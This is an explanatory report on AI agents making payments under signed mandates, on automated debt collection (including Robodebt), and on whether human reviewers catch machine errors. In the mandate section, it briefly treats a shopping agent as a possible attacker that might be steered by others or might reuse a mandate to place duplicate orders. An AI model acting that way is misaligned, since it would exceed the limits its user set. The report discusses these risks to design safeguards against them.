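1. The agent drafts two *open* mandates, which set limits without naming a final order. The Checkout Mandate lists the two shops and the acceptable products. The Payment Mandate lists the shops again and sets the $120 maximum. Both expire after 48 hours.
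2. The trusted surface shows her the drafts. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, so anyone who copied the mandates would also need the agent's secret key to use them. She can now put her phone away.
3. Twenty hours later, the agent finds the shoes for $112. The shop signs an order at that price, and the agent signs a closed version of each mandate with its own key.
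4. The credential provider compares the closed Payment Mandate with the open one. Since $112 is below the limit and the shop is on the list, it releases a *token*, a temporary substitute for her card number.
5. The shop checks that the closed Checkout Mandate matches its current order and meets her constraints. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
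6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which record whether the purchase succeeded.

The shop's signature commits the shop to the goods and price it offered. UCP, Google's separate protocol for connecting shops with agents, also requires businesses to sign the checkout.

Splitting the authority into two mandates gives the woman some privacy as well. The shop receives the Checkout Mandate, which doesn't contain her $120 limit, so it doesn't know that she would still pay if it raised the price from $112 to $119. This protection disappears if the shop is also its own payment processor, which the protocol allows.

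The checks would treat other purchases as follows:

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size 9 for $112 from a named shop | Passes | It meets every constraint |
| Size 9 for $128 from a named shop | Fails | The payment is above $120 |
| Size 9 for $112 plus $9 delivery | Fails | The limit applies to the whole payment, which is $121 |
| Size 9 for $112 from a third shop | Fails | The shop is not on either list |
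| Size 9 for $112 after 50 hours | Fails | The mandates have expired |
| Size 8 for $112 from a named shop | Passes unless a constraint covers size | The price, shop and time are all acceptable |

Whether the shop must reject the last purchase depends on which items the woman's mandate lists. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of constraint, one for the shops and one for the products and their quantities, so there is no separate constraint for size. The shop's software compares item numbers, which can include a size. In the specification's sample, the number for a gold trainer ends in "womens_9_0". If the mandate lists only the size 9 item, the shop must reject a size 8, but if it lists every size, or no products at all, the size 8 will pass.

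The agent drafts that list, so it can contain a misunderstanding before she signs. In the same sample, the product's title in the open mandate doesn't mention size. If the screen showed her only the titles, she couldn't notice the error.

### Limits for regular payments

AP2's *Payment Mandate* also lets a user restrict the payees, the cards or accounts the agent uses, the amount and the payment date. For repeat payments, she can set how often the agent may pay and how much it may spend in total. To enforce these two limits, the checking software must keep a record of earlier payments.

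The man with the misread electricity meter could use these to let his agent pay his supplier once a month, up to £120 each time and £1,200 over the year. The £120 limit would block payment of the £900 bill. A £90 request from a fraudster posing as the supplier would also fail, because the fraudster is not on the list of payees. But if the man approves a list that includes the fraudster's details, a £90 payment to the fraudster will pass every check.

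The spending limit also has to be entered in the right units. The definition of the maximum payment calls for whole cents, so the woman's $120 limit should appear as 12000. But the short example beneath the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If her agent wrote 12000 and the credential provider's software expected dollars, her limit would become $12,000. Fixed code would enforce that wrong limit, so companies need to test that their systems read each other's mandates the same way.

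Companies may invent new kinds of constraint, such as one for shoe size, but software that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is safer than ignoring the constraint, which could let the agent exceed its authority. The shop can then bring the user back to approve the order herself. But a user who sets detailed limits will be interrupted more often until many shops support them, and she may respond by setting fewer.

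### What a mandate proves

If the woman later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts can show which limits somebody approved, which agent placed the order, what the shop offered, and whether the order stayed within the limits. Matching hashes link these records, which are much better evidence than a card number and a chat log. AP2 leaves the handling of disputes to others, and law and card-network rules determine who bears the loss.

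The mandates don't prove that she read the screen properly, that the agent understood her, that the shoes are any good, or that the shop will send them. If another listed shop had the same pair for $85, the $112 purchase would still be valid. The protocol's designers accept that an agent under someone else's influence may buy the wrong thing, and they aim to cap the resulting loss.

That cap might not stop the agent from buying two pairs when the woman wants only one. If the agent signed orders with both shops at the same time, each shop would see a valid $112 purchase and neither would know about the other. The protocol forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the designers treat the agent as a potential attacker. They suggest putting fixed code in charge of the agent's signing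 key, so that the code can refuse to sign a second order. The credential provider could also catch the duplicate, since both requests pass through it. US brokers must reject orders that look like duplicates, but the protocol only permits credential providers to do so.

The value of the evidence also depends on who signed the open mandates. The woman's phone or wallet can sign with a credential from an organisation that shops trust, such as her bank. Or the company that supplies the agent can show her the mandate on its own trusted surface and sign with the company's key. The signature then proves only that the company recorded her approval, which is weaker evidence if she is in dispute with that company. One company may hold all five roles, in which case nobody independent checks anything.

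A prescription resembles an open mandate in some ways. A doctor signs it, it names a drug and a dose, it expires, and a pharmacist checks it before dispensing the drug. It has the same weakness as the shoe order, since the lisinopril renewal would pass all of these checks. To prevent that renewal, a mandate for medical agents would need to include a recent test result, signed by the laboratory so that the agent could not invent one.

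### Where other schemes put the limit

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a cardholder authorised. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) explains that the record links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase. Each company sees only the details it needs. When the cardholder is absent, the shop can consult the record and decide whether to ask her for confirmation. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, and when he wrote in March 2026, the company still planned to build the record into Agent Pay, its payment service for agents.

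Verifiable Intent overlaps with Google's protocol, and the two companies have given both to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik says Google's protocol standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. The evidence can act as a hard limit only if software that can refuse the payment receives it and checks it before the money moves. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because it never reached such software.

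Visa's scheme, Intelligent Commerce, also works through the existing card network. An agent receives a token instead of the card number, and Visa can compare a payment request with the user's instructions. Both card companies also register agents and give them a way to identify themselves, so shops can tell them from malicious bots. This doesn't stop a registered agent from making a mistake, such as ordering the wrong size.

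OpenAI and the payments company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. After the user confirms an order, Stripe issues a token that works at only one shop and for a limited time, and refuses any charge above a set amount. The agent never sees the card number. These limits are tight, but they apply to an order the user has just approved, which leaves open the harder question of what an agent may buy when the user is away.

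Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for things like data or computing time without an account or a card. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a little-used message in the web's basic protocol. When an agent requests a paid page, the website replies with a price. The agent sends a signed payment, usually in a *stablecoin*, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, and gets the page. The price doesn't limit how much the agent may spend in a day, so that limit has to come from the agent's digital wallet. Without one, the agent can spend the whole balance, as the models in Alpha Arena could with their $10,000, and there is no card network to reverse a completed stablecoin payment.

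| Scheme | Where the limit sits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | In mandates that the user approves | The shop, the credential provider and sometimes the card network |
| Mastercard | In a signed record of the user's instructions and a card token | The card network, the card issuer and the shop |
| Visa | In the user's instructions and a card token | The card network and the card issuer |
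| OpenAI and Stripe | In a token for one shop, with a maximum amount and an expiry time | Stripe |
| x402 | In the agent's wallet, if somebody has set a limit there | The wallet's software |

These schemes can work together. For example, Google's protocol can supply the mandate for an x402 payment, which would give the stablecoin purchase the spending limit it otherwise lacks. Shops still have to pay to support several systems at once. Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, is working with Visa and Mastercard to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Compatibility also matters for safety, because the next company to handle a payment can't enforce a limit that its software can't read.

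### The IMF's three layers

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a framework in April 2026 for deciding where a model's judgement belongs in a payment. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, divide the process into three layers:

1. In the *intent* layer, an agent interprets what the user wants, compares products and proposes a payment.
2. In the *authorisation* layer, fixed rules accept or reject the proposal. They include mandates, spending caps and sanctions lists.
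3. In the *settlement* layer, card networks and bank payment systems move the money.

Davidovic and Tourpe would confine the agent to the intent layer. It can search, negotiate and change its choices there, because nothing it does at that stage costs the user anything. A proposal that breaks a rule goes back to the agent for revision. If the proposal passes, it becomes a payment instruction, which the settlement system carries out unchanged.

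The case for keeping authorisation and settlement *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same result, begins with how language models work. A model chooses each word from a range of likely ones, so it can give different answers to the same question. It may also state something false with confidence. These flaws are much more tolerable in a list of suggested shoes, which the user or a fixed rule can reject, than in a system whose payments are legally final. Fixed rules also let an auditor establish why a payment went through by running the same check on the same data.

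Davidovic and Tourpe don't think it is enough for engineers to turn down a model's randomness until it nearly always gives the same answer. Such a model still doesn't apply a rule that a court could examine, and nobody can guarantee that it will reproduce any particular decision. They acknowledge that people have to use judgement when writing the fixed rules, and that agents could do some useful work in settlement, such as matching payments to invoices. Keeping agents out of settlement gives up some efficiency in return for legal certainty.

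The layers are harder to separate in practice. Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud since the 1990s, and Davidovic and Tourpe describe a Visa tool that scores transfers between bank accounts and can approve or decline them automatically. If a bank's fixed rule declines every payment that scores above 90, the model's score largely determines which payments go through, although Davidovic and Tourpe hold that such systems inform authorisation without performing it. The arrangement is still safer than letting a shopping agent authorise its own purchases, because a fraud model can wrongly pass or block a payment but cannot start one.

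The framework also leaves a legal problem. Most payment laws require that a bank can trace each payment to an instruction from the account holder or her legal representative, but the woman approved only a set of limits and never saw the $112 order. Davidovic and Tourpe conclude that the law needs a broader idea of authorisation, based on mandates that others can verify. Even with that change and three well-separated layers, the agent could still order the wrong size without breaking a rule. Separating the layers limits the damage a bad choice can do, but the quality of the choice still depends on the agent.

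### How far delegation has gone

Companies have built systems that can make purchases unattended, but people don't use them much yet. In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption as early and limited, with most products helping people find and compare goods and a person normally making the final decision. Amazon's "Buy for Me" goes further by completing purchases on other shops' websites when a customer asks. Google's commerce protocol, launched in January 2026, lets people buy from retailers such as Etsy and Wayfair within Google's AI search or its Gemini assistant.

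In March 2026, OpenAI pulled back from Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that used the protocol it had created with Stripe, and let shops use their own checkouts instead. With the shop handling the last step, a person again looks at the basket and pays.

Google's material suggests that purchases under open mandates are still at an early stage. The sample agents in AP2's documentation use imitation payment services, so developers can try the whole process without moving money. The same documentation describes truly delegated purchases on Google's shopping services as coming in the near future. The protocol started with credit and debit cards, and instant bank transfers are on its roadmap. Version 0.2 already lets a user restrict which companies may start a transfer from her bank account. Extending agents' authority to bank accounts would increase the risk to users, because a cardholder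 can often dispute a charge, while an instant transfer is usually hard to recover.

Forecasts of agent spending far exceed anything these products have shown so far. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, cites an estimate from the consultancy McKinsey that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce a year by 2030. He also writes, in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), that the industry still has no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction. His organisation develops standards for this purpose, so it has an interest in people believing both claims.

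Mills reports that one in five UK adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, though surveys measure willingness rather than use. Demand is strongest where choices feel complex or the stakes are high, particularly in debt advice, pensions and investments. These are also the areas where a mandate would help least. A user can cap the price of shoes and list the right item number, but she would struggle to write a constraint that rules out unsuitable pensions, because judging suitability is what she needs help with.

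About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Mills found that few people realise that advice from these tools lacks the formal routes to redress that come with regulated advice.

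## What happens when software decides who owes a debt or collects it?

A spending mandate protects someone who has chosen to use an agent, but debt collectors use software on people who have not chosen it, cannot set its limits and may not owe the money.

Suppose the man with the misread meter refuses to pay his £900 electricity bill. To get the money, the company needs the power to declare that he owes £900, to decide to contact him, to persuade him to pay and, if that fails, to take the money from his wages or bank account. Software can hold any one of these four powers without the others.

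| Power | What software does today | What people usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to contact | Ranks debtors, and at some agencies decides whom to call | Make the calls |
| Persuading | Phones debtors about small or recent debts | Take over larger and older debts |
| Declaring that a debt exists | Compares records and calculates an amount | Confirm the debt, if the law or the organisation requires it |
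| Taking the money | Calculates and transfers the deductions | Authorise them, as officials or judges |

A badly chosen phone call wastes a few minutes, but a false debt is much worse because it makes every later step in collecting it wrong too. Better persuasion adds to the harm by making someone more likely to pay £900 they don't owe.

### Choosing whom to call

No collection agency can phone every debtor every day. In *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Wang prioritized the debtors for whom a call was estimated to make the most difference, because some of the people most likely to pay would have paid anyway. In a field experiment, this method collected more debt with fewer resources than the schedule the business had used for years.

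Yijun Zhou and Wang then studied an experiment at a Dutch collection agency, which randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups in June 2020, according to the trial's registration, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024). Collection officers decided when to call 3,885 of them, and an algorithm decided for the other 3,954. The same team of people made the calls in both groups, so any difference came from the choice of calls rather than the callers' skill at persuasion. The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls.

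Some of its advantage came from notes that collectors had typed after earlier conversations, which helped it predict who would repay and suggested why others hadn't. An agency that replaced its human callers would also lose the people who write these notes. In a *Law Review (Economics)* commentary on the paper, Boltz (2024) writes that talking to borrowers about the consequences of not paying had little effect on whether they paid.

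The algorithm's executive role here was narrow, because it could only start a conversation between two people. CJIB, the Dutch state agency that collects fines, gives its software even less authority. If someone ignores a second reminder about a traffic fine, the next legal step is a bailiff, whose costs the person has to pay. CJIB's *Telephone Collection (Wahv)* describes a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that suggests whom to phone before the case goes to a bailiff. The tree uses only the amount outstanding, the type of offence and the person's payment history for traffic fines. An employee makes the final choice after checking, for example, whether the person has just applied to pay in instalments.

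The employee can easily drop a needless call from the list, but she is less likely to notice that the software left somebody off it. That person may then face a bailiff when a phone call could have arranged instalments.

### Persuading people to pay

A large online lender in China began using AI callers in 2018 and assigned some of its borrowers to them at random. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the lender's debt collection between April 2021 and December 2023.

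This AI was much simpler than today's language models, and borrowers could easily hear that it wasn't human. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or denying the debt, and answered from a script. If a borrower said he owed nothing, it asked him to think back over his borrowing. It might refer him to customer service at the end of the call, but the script didn't require it to check whether the lender was wrong.

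The lender normally left debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal outstanding to the AI permanently, and passed larger ones to human collectors by the sixth day after the missed payment. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so comparing debts just below and just above the cutoff, a method called *regression discontinuity*, comes close to a randomised trial. After a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had. After a year, the gap was still about 5 points. About 80% of the debts just above the cutoff also started with the AI, so the comparison understates how much worse the AI did in the first few days.

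The randomised experiment covered larger debts owed by people who had fallen behind for the second time. Human callers handled half of these cases throughout. The AI handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and then human callers took over.

| Days after the missed payment | Shortfall when the AI called first (percentage points of the overdue amount) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
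| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

Human callers recovered most of the shortfall within days, but never all of it. Borrowers who had heard from the AI for only four days had repaid about 1% less a year later. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

Borrowers whose first call came from a new employee, or from a human caller at a weekend, also paid less at the start, but they soon caught up. Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with an AI does some particular harm. They can't be sure, because even these human callers did much better than the AI, and a person as ineffective as the AI might have the same effect.

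The AI's main weakness was in getting promises to pay. When borrowers first answered the phone, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human caller. Promises made to the AI were also less closely linked to payment. Among borrowers who spoke to a person, those who promised were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't, compared with 13 points among those who spoke to the AI. People may mind less about breaking a promise to a machine.

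Some of the human advantage came from tactics that a regulator might not want an AI to copy. Each borrower had named two "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, and human callers soon rang them more often than the AI did. In April 2022 the lender stopped all calls to these contacts during the first four days. The AI's shortfall over those four days then fell from 13.3 points to 9.4.

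Repayment is also a poor measure of how borrowers fare. A payment made with money the borrower needed for rent counts as a success in the experiment. Lenders may have reason to accept a less effective caller because it costs less. After subtracting salaries, Choi and colleagues found that the AI did about as well as people on smaller debts but slightly worse on larger ones.

### Callers built on language models

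The last version of the AI in that study went into use in October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. A modern language model may be more persuasive because it can understand and respond to an unexpected explanation. Newer studies test this ability on simulated debtors.

In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models negotiate with simulated debtors. Another language model played every debtor, using personalities based on 1,000 real conversations. Most of the 16 reached an agreement in fewer than three-quarters of cases. Two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reached one in 89% and 52% of cases respectively.

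The models also tended to give too much away, for example by offering large discounts, so a lender that let an AI settle debts would want a minimum settlement set in fixed code. An agreement in a simulation also doesn't show that a real debtor would pay. Simulated debtors have no rent to pay, and the lender's AI in China did worst at getting promises that people kept. Several of the researchers work for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

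A Thai company, Amity, has tried to limit what an AI collector can say. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a model that chooses what to say from a catalogue the creditor has approved and never composes a sentence itself. Fixed code fills in details such as the amount. If the catalogue contains no threats, the AI cannot make one.

An approved sentence can still do harm at the wrong moment. It is lawful to tell a debtor "You owe 5,000 baht," but not to say it to his mother if she picks up the phone. After training, the model passed 40 of 43 scripted tests, up from 15. But in a typical procedure, software could check only 8 of the 35 rules, and the model had to follow the rest from written instructions.

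Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues used the same document to train the model and to generate its tests. When they audited the document, they found 11 defects, three of which the automatic scoring could not detect. A model that follows a wrong rule gets full marks if the tests are based on the same rule.

### How debtors might feel about it

Some debtors might prefer an AI caller to a human one. For *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) recruited 3,514 people in eleven European countries and gave each a script of a phone call about an unpaid invoice, with either a person or an AI as the caller. Both versions ended with an instalment plan.

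The clearest difference was in shame. After adjusting for age, sex and country, Goetze and colleagues estimated that 11% of people who read the AI version would feel stigmatised, compared with 19% for the human version. Readers found the human slightly fairer (90% versus 87%) and more empathetic (79% versus 75%). They trusted the information in both versions about equally.

The participants were imagining a debt, and many may never have had a collector call them. The human script also described a longer wait, which may explain why participants rated the AI as more efficient. Clajus and Stricker work for PAIR Finance, a Berlin debt collection company that could benefit from evidence that people accept AI collectors.

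The result does fit the Chinese experiment. A debtor who feels less judged by a machine may also feel less bound by promises he makes to it. He could then feel less distress but owe more in late fees.

### American rules for AI voices

In the United States, AI voice collectors fall under older laws on automated calls and debt collection. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice, so a company generally needs a person's consent before using one to call their mobile phone. The FCC treats borrowers who gave the lender their number as having consented to calls about that debt, but they can withdraw consent. If a company calls without consent, the borrower can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law deliberately. The Supreme Court decided in June 2025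 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the law, so a judge could disagree with it about AI voices.

The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act adds rules about how collectors communicate. It mainly covers companies that collect debts owed to others, and usually not lenders that collect their own. The collector must disclose that it is trying to collect a debt, and generally may not discuss the debt with the debtor's family or colleagues. As Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note, a collector that calls more than seven times in seven days is presumed to be harassing the debtor. The Chinese lender's human callers tried each borrower about six times on the first day, so they would have exceeded the American limit on the second day.

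Fixed code can easily count calls and check the time of day, but a machine has more difficulty recognising that a person disputes the debt. If the debtor objects in writing within 30 days of receiving the required notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent him verification. A debtor who tells an AI on the phone that the meter reading is wrong has not triggered this duty, though he might reasonably think he has.

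The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Companies can lose business by disclosing this. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI offered borrowers a loan renewal, and its success rate fell by 80% when it said at the start that it was an AI.

### How Robodebt created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a faulty calculation. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

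Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only yearly earnings. Robodebt used a method called *income averaging*, which divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the second half. She correctly reports that she has no earnings while she is on benefit.

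| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Earnings after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

The yearly totals match, but averaging gives her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight when she earned nothing. Under the income test for the main unemployment benefit in late 2016, a single person earning that much in a fortnight would have lost about A$520 of a payment of roughly A$530. Over 13 such fortnights, the calculation produces a false debt of about A$6,800.

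Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, so it was least accurate for many of the people it targeted. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially exposed to errors, because a summer job and a term on benefit can fall in the same tax year.

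The department also reversed the burden of proof. The government should have had to show that the woman had been overpaid, but the department sent her a letter asking her to explain the difference between its records and hers. If she could not find payslips from several years earlier, or the letter went to an old address, the department treated the average as her real income and claimed a debt from her on that basis.

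Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the department was sending about that many letters a week. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

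The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. That month the government stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone and conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato. The government had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 for a debt she hadn't known about, after sending letters to an old address. When officials checked her actual pay, they found she had been overpaid less than A$2.

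The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging did not fit the law. Tribunals had also ruled against the method in individual cases. The department did not appeal those rulings or change its general practice, so it kept sending the letters to other people even though those who complained could win.

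Some people went without food, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the unlawful debts it raised. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that a bill on the payments passed in September. The bill exempts the payments from tax and benefit income tests, and people should receive the money before the end of the year (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

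Robodebt's central error was a simple rule, division by 26. The software learned nothing from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. It is still relevant to AI because it was as consistent and easy to audit as the fixed rules that authorise payments, yet an auditor who repeated the calculation would have got the same wrong debt. Fixed code applies a rule consistently, but somebody still has to establish that the rule is accurate and lawful.

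A learning system could make the same mistake less visibly. If a model estimated fortnightly earnings from yearly totals and hundreds of other details, it might be right more often than Robodebt. But an outside expert would have no single formula to reject, and each person would have to dispute the estimate of her own earnings.

In November 2026, Australia's tax office paused letters to employers about unpaid superannuation, their compulsory pension contributions for workers, after reports compared the letters with Robodebt. Tse (2026), in *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*, quotes the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, as saying that the office was improving its processes.

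### Taking the money

A private collector usually needs a court's permission to take money from somebody's wages. In the United States, federal law then limits the amount taken, in most cases, to 25% of earnings after tax and other compulsory deductions. Governments often have stronger powers. The US Department of Education can, without going to court, order an employer to hand over up to 15% of a former student's pay for a defaulted federal loan.

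In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can order employers to deduct overpaid benefits from wages. The tax authority can take unpaid tax of £1,000 or more directly from a bank account, but it must leave at least £5,000 across the person's accounts and has promised that an officer will visit them first. The £5,000 floor can work as a hard limit, while the visit gives the officer a chance to find out whether the person is ill or the bill is wrong.

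The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 extends the DWP's debt recovery powers to bank accounts. The new power is aimed at people who owe money but no longer receive benefits and aren't on an employer's payroll. The DWP can order a bank to pay it a lump sum or regular instalments. It must first examine bank statements to judge what the person can afford, give notice of the planned deduction and consider any objections. The person can ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal. The Act gives similar powers to Cabinet Office fraud investigators, who can use them only if the person accepts the debt or a court or tribunal has confirmed it.

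Another part of the Act lets the DWP require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits but seem to break the rules, for example because they hold too much in savings. Ministers told Parliament that a match alone would not prove fraud or error, and that an official would decide what to do. The search therefore helps choose whom to investigate, while people still hold the power to declare a debt or order a deduction. This division is separate from people's general rights against automated decisions.

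Software can also protect debtors at this stage. When a creditor takes part of a person's income, Dutch law leaves that person a minimum amount to live on. The public register that describes CJIB's phone calls also lists a set of fixed rules for calculating this amount, automatically as far as possible. The calculation still needs accurate facts about the person's household and income.

The British safeguards would have given Amato some protection, since an official would have had to consider her objections before taking her money. But she couldn't have objected to a letter that went to an old address. An official who saw only the amount of her debt would have had no reason to doubt it. To find the mistake, the official would have needed a record of Amato's pay for each fortnight, which Robodebt never required anyone to obtain.

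## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

An official with Amato's pay records could have seen that the debt was false, but only by reading them and redoing the calculation. Many controls in finance and medicine depend on someone in the same position, such as the doctor who signs a renewal or the customer who taps "approve". Experiments suggest that people in this position often miss the machine's errors.

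### Approving and deciding are different tasks

Suppose an AI recommends 100 renewals and 98 are right. To find the other two, a doctor has to open every record and consider each patient as carefully as if she were prescribing the drug herself, even though this won't change the decision in 98 cases. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 98% of the time and would agree with the AI 100% of the time. The 91% agreement in Utah could therefore come from good recommendations, doctors' trust in the AI, or both.

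A doctor deciding for herself starts by asking what the patient needs, while one approving an AI's recommendation starts with an answer and looks for something wrong with it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes *errors of commission*, in which people follow bad advice, from *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A doctor who sees a high potassium result but renews lisinopril because the AI recommended it makes an error of commission. If she never looks for the result because nothing on the screen mentions potassium, she makes an error of omission.

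According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide their attention. Because attention is limited, people tend to give less of it to a task that a machine nearly always gets right.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for reviewing an AI's work, reviewers will miss a larger share of its errors as it improves and makes fewer of them.

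Rejecting an AI's suggestion often takes more work than accepting it. A doctor can approve a prescription renewal with one click, but to reject it she may have to write a reason and phone the patient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

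### Doctors who received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on a standard scale of suspicion. Each came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the researchers had made it up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

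| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a similar trial with a language model. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

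Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who received only unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores on the other three by about 28 points.

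The course did not make the doctors immune. Every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped at all.

Other experiments found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Doctors may be just as vulnerable to bad advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by humans and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors' decisions worse regardless of its label.

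The advice in these experiments was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases, far more often than advice from a good product would be. That gave participants more chances to become suspicious than a doctor in an ordinary clinic would have. On the other hand, no real patient depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives a better idea of the balance between benefit and harm, because it tested a real and much more accurate system. Pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without the AI's help. In 477 of 5,264 readings, they were wrong without the AI and right with it. In 32 readings they did worse with it, including 12 in which they adopted its mistake.

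The AI helped the pathologists much more than it misled them, but they missed most of its mistakes. It was wrong in 120 readings, and their final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93, so they caught at most 27 of its errors. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the AI. The samples that were hard for the AI may also have been hard for them, in which case more vigilance would not have helped much.

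### Lending, fraud alerts and Horizon

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay loans, with help from a statistical risk score. The participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. Professional loan officers might do better, because they have training and could lose their jobs over bad loans.

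Bank staff who investigate fraud alerts often have the opposite problem, because most of the alerts are false. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to rely on a machine too little. A fraud team may therefore dismiss an alert about a real theft for the same reason that a doctor approves a bad renewal: it takes less effort to give the answer that is usually right.

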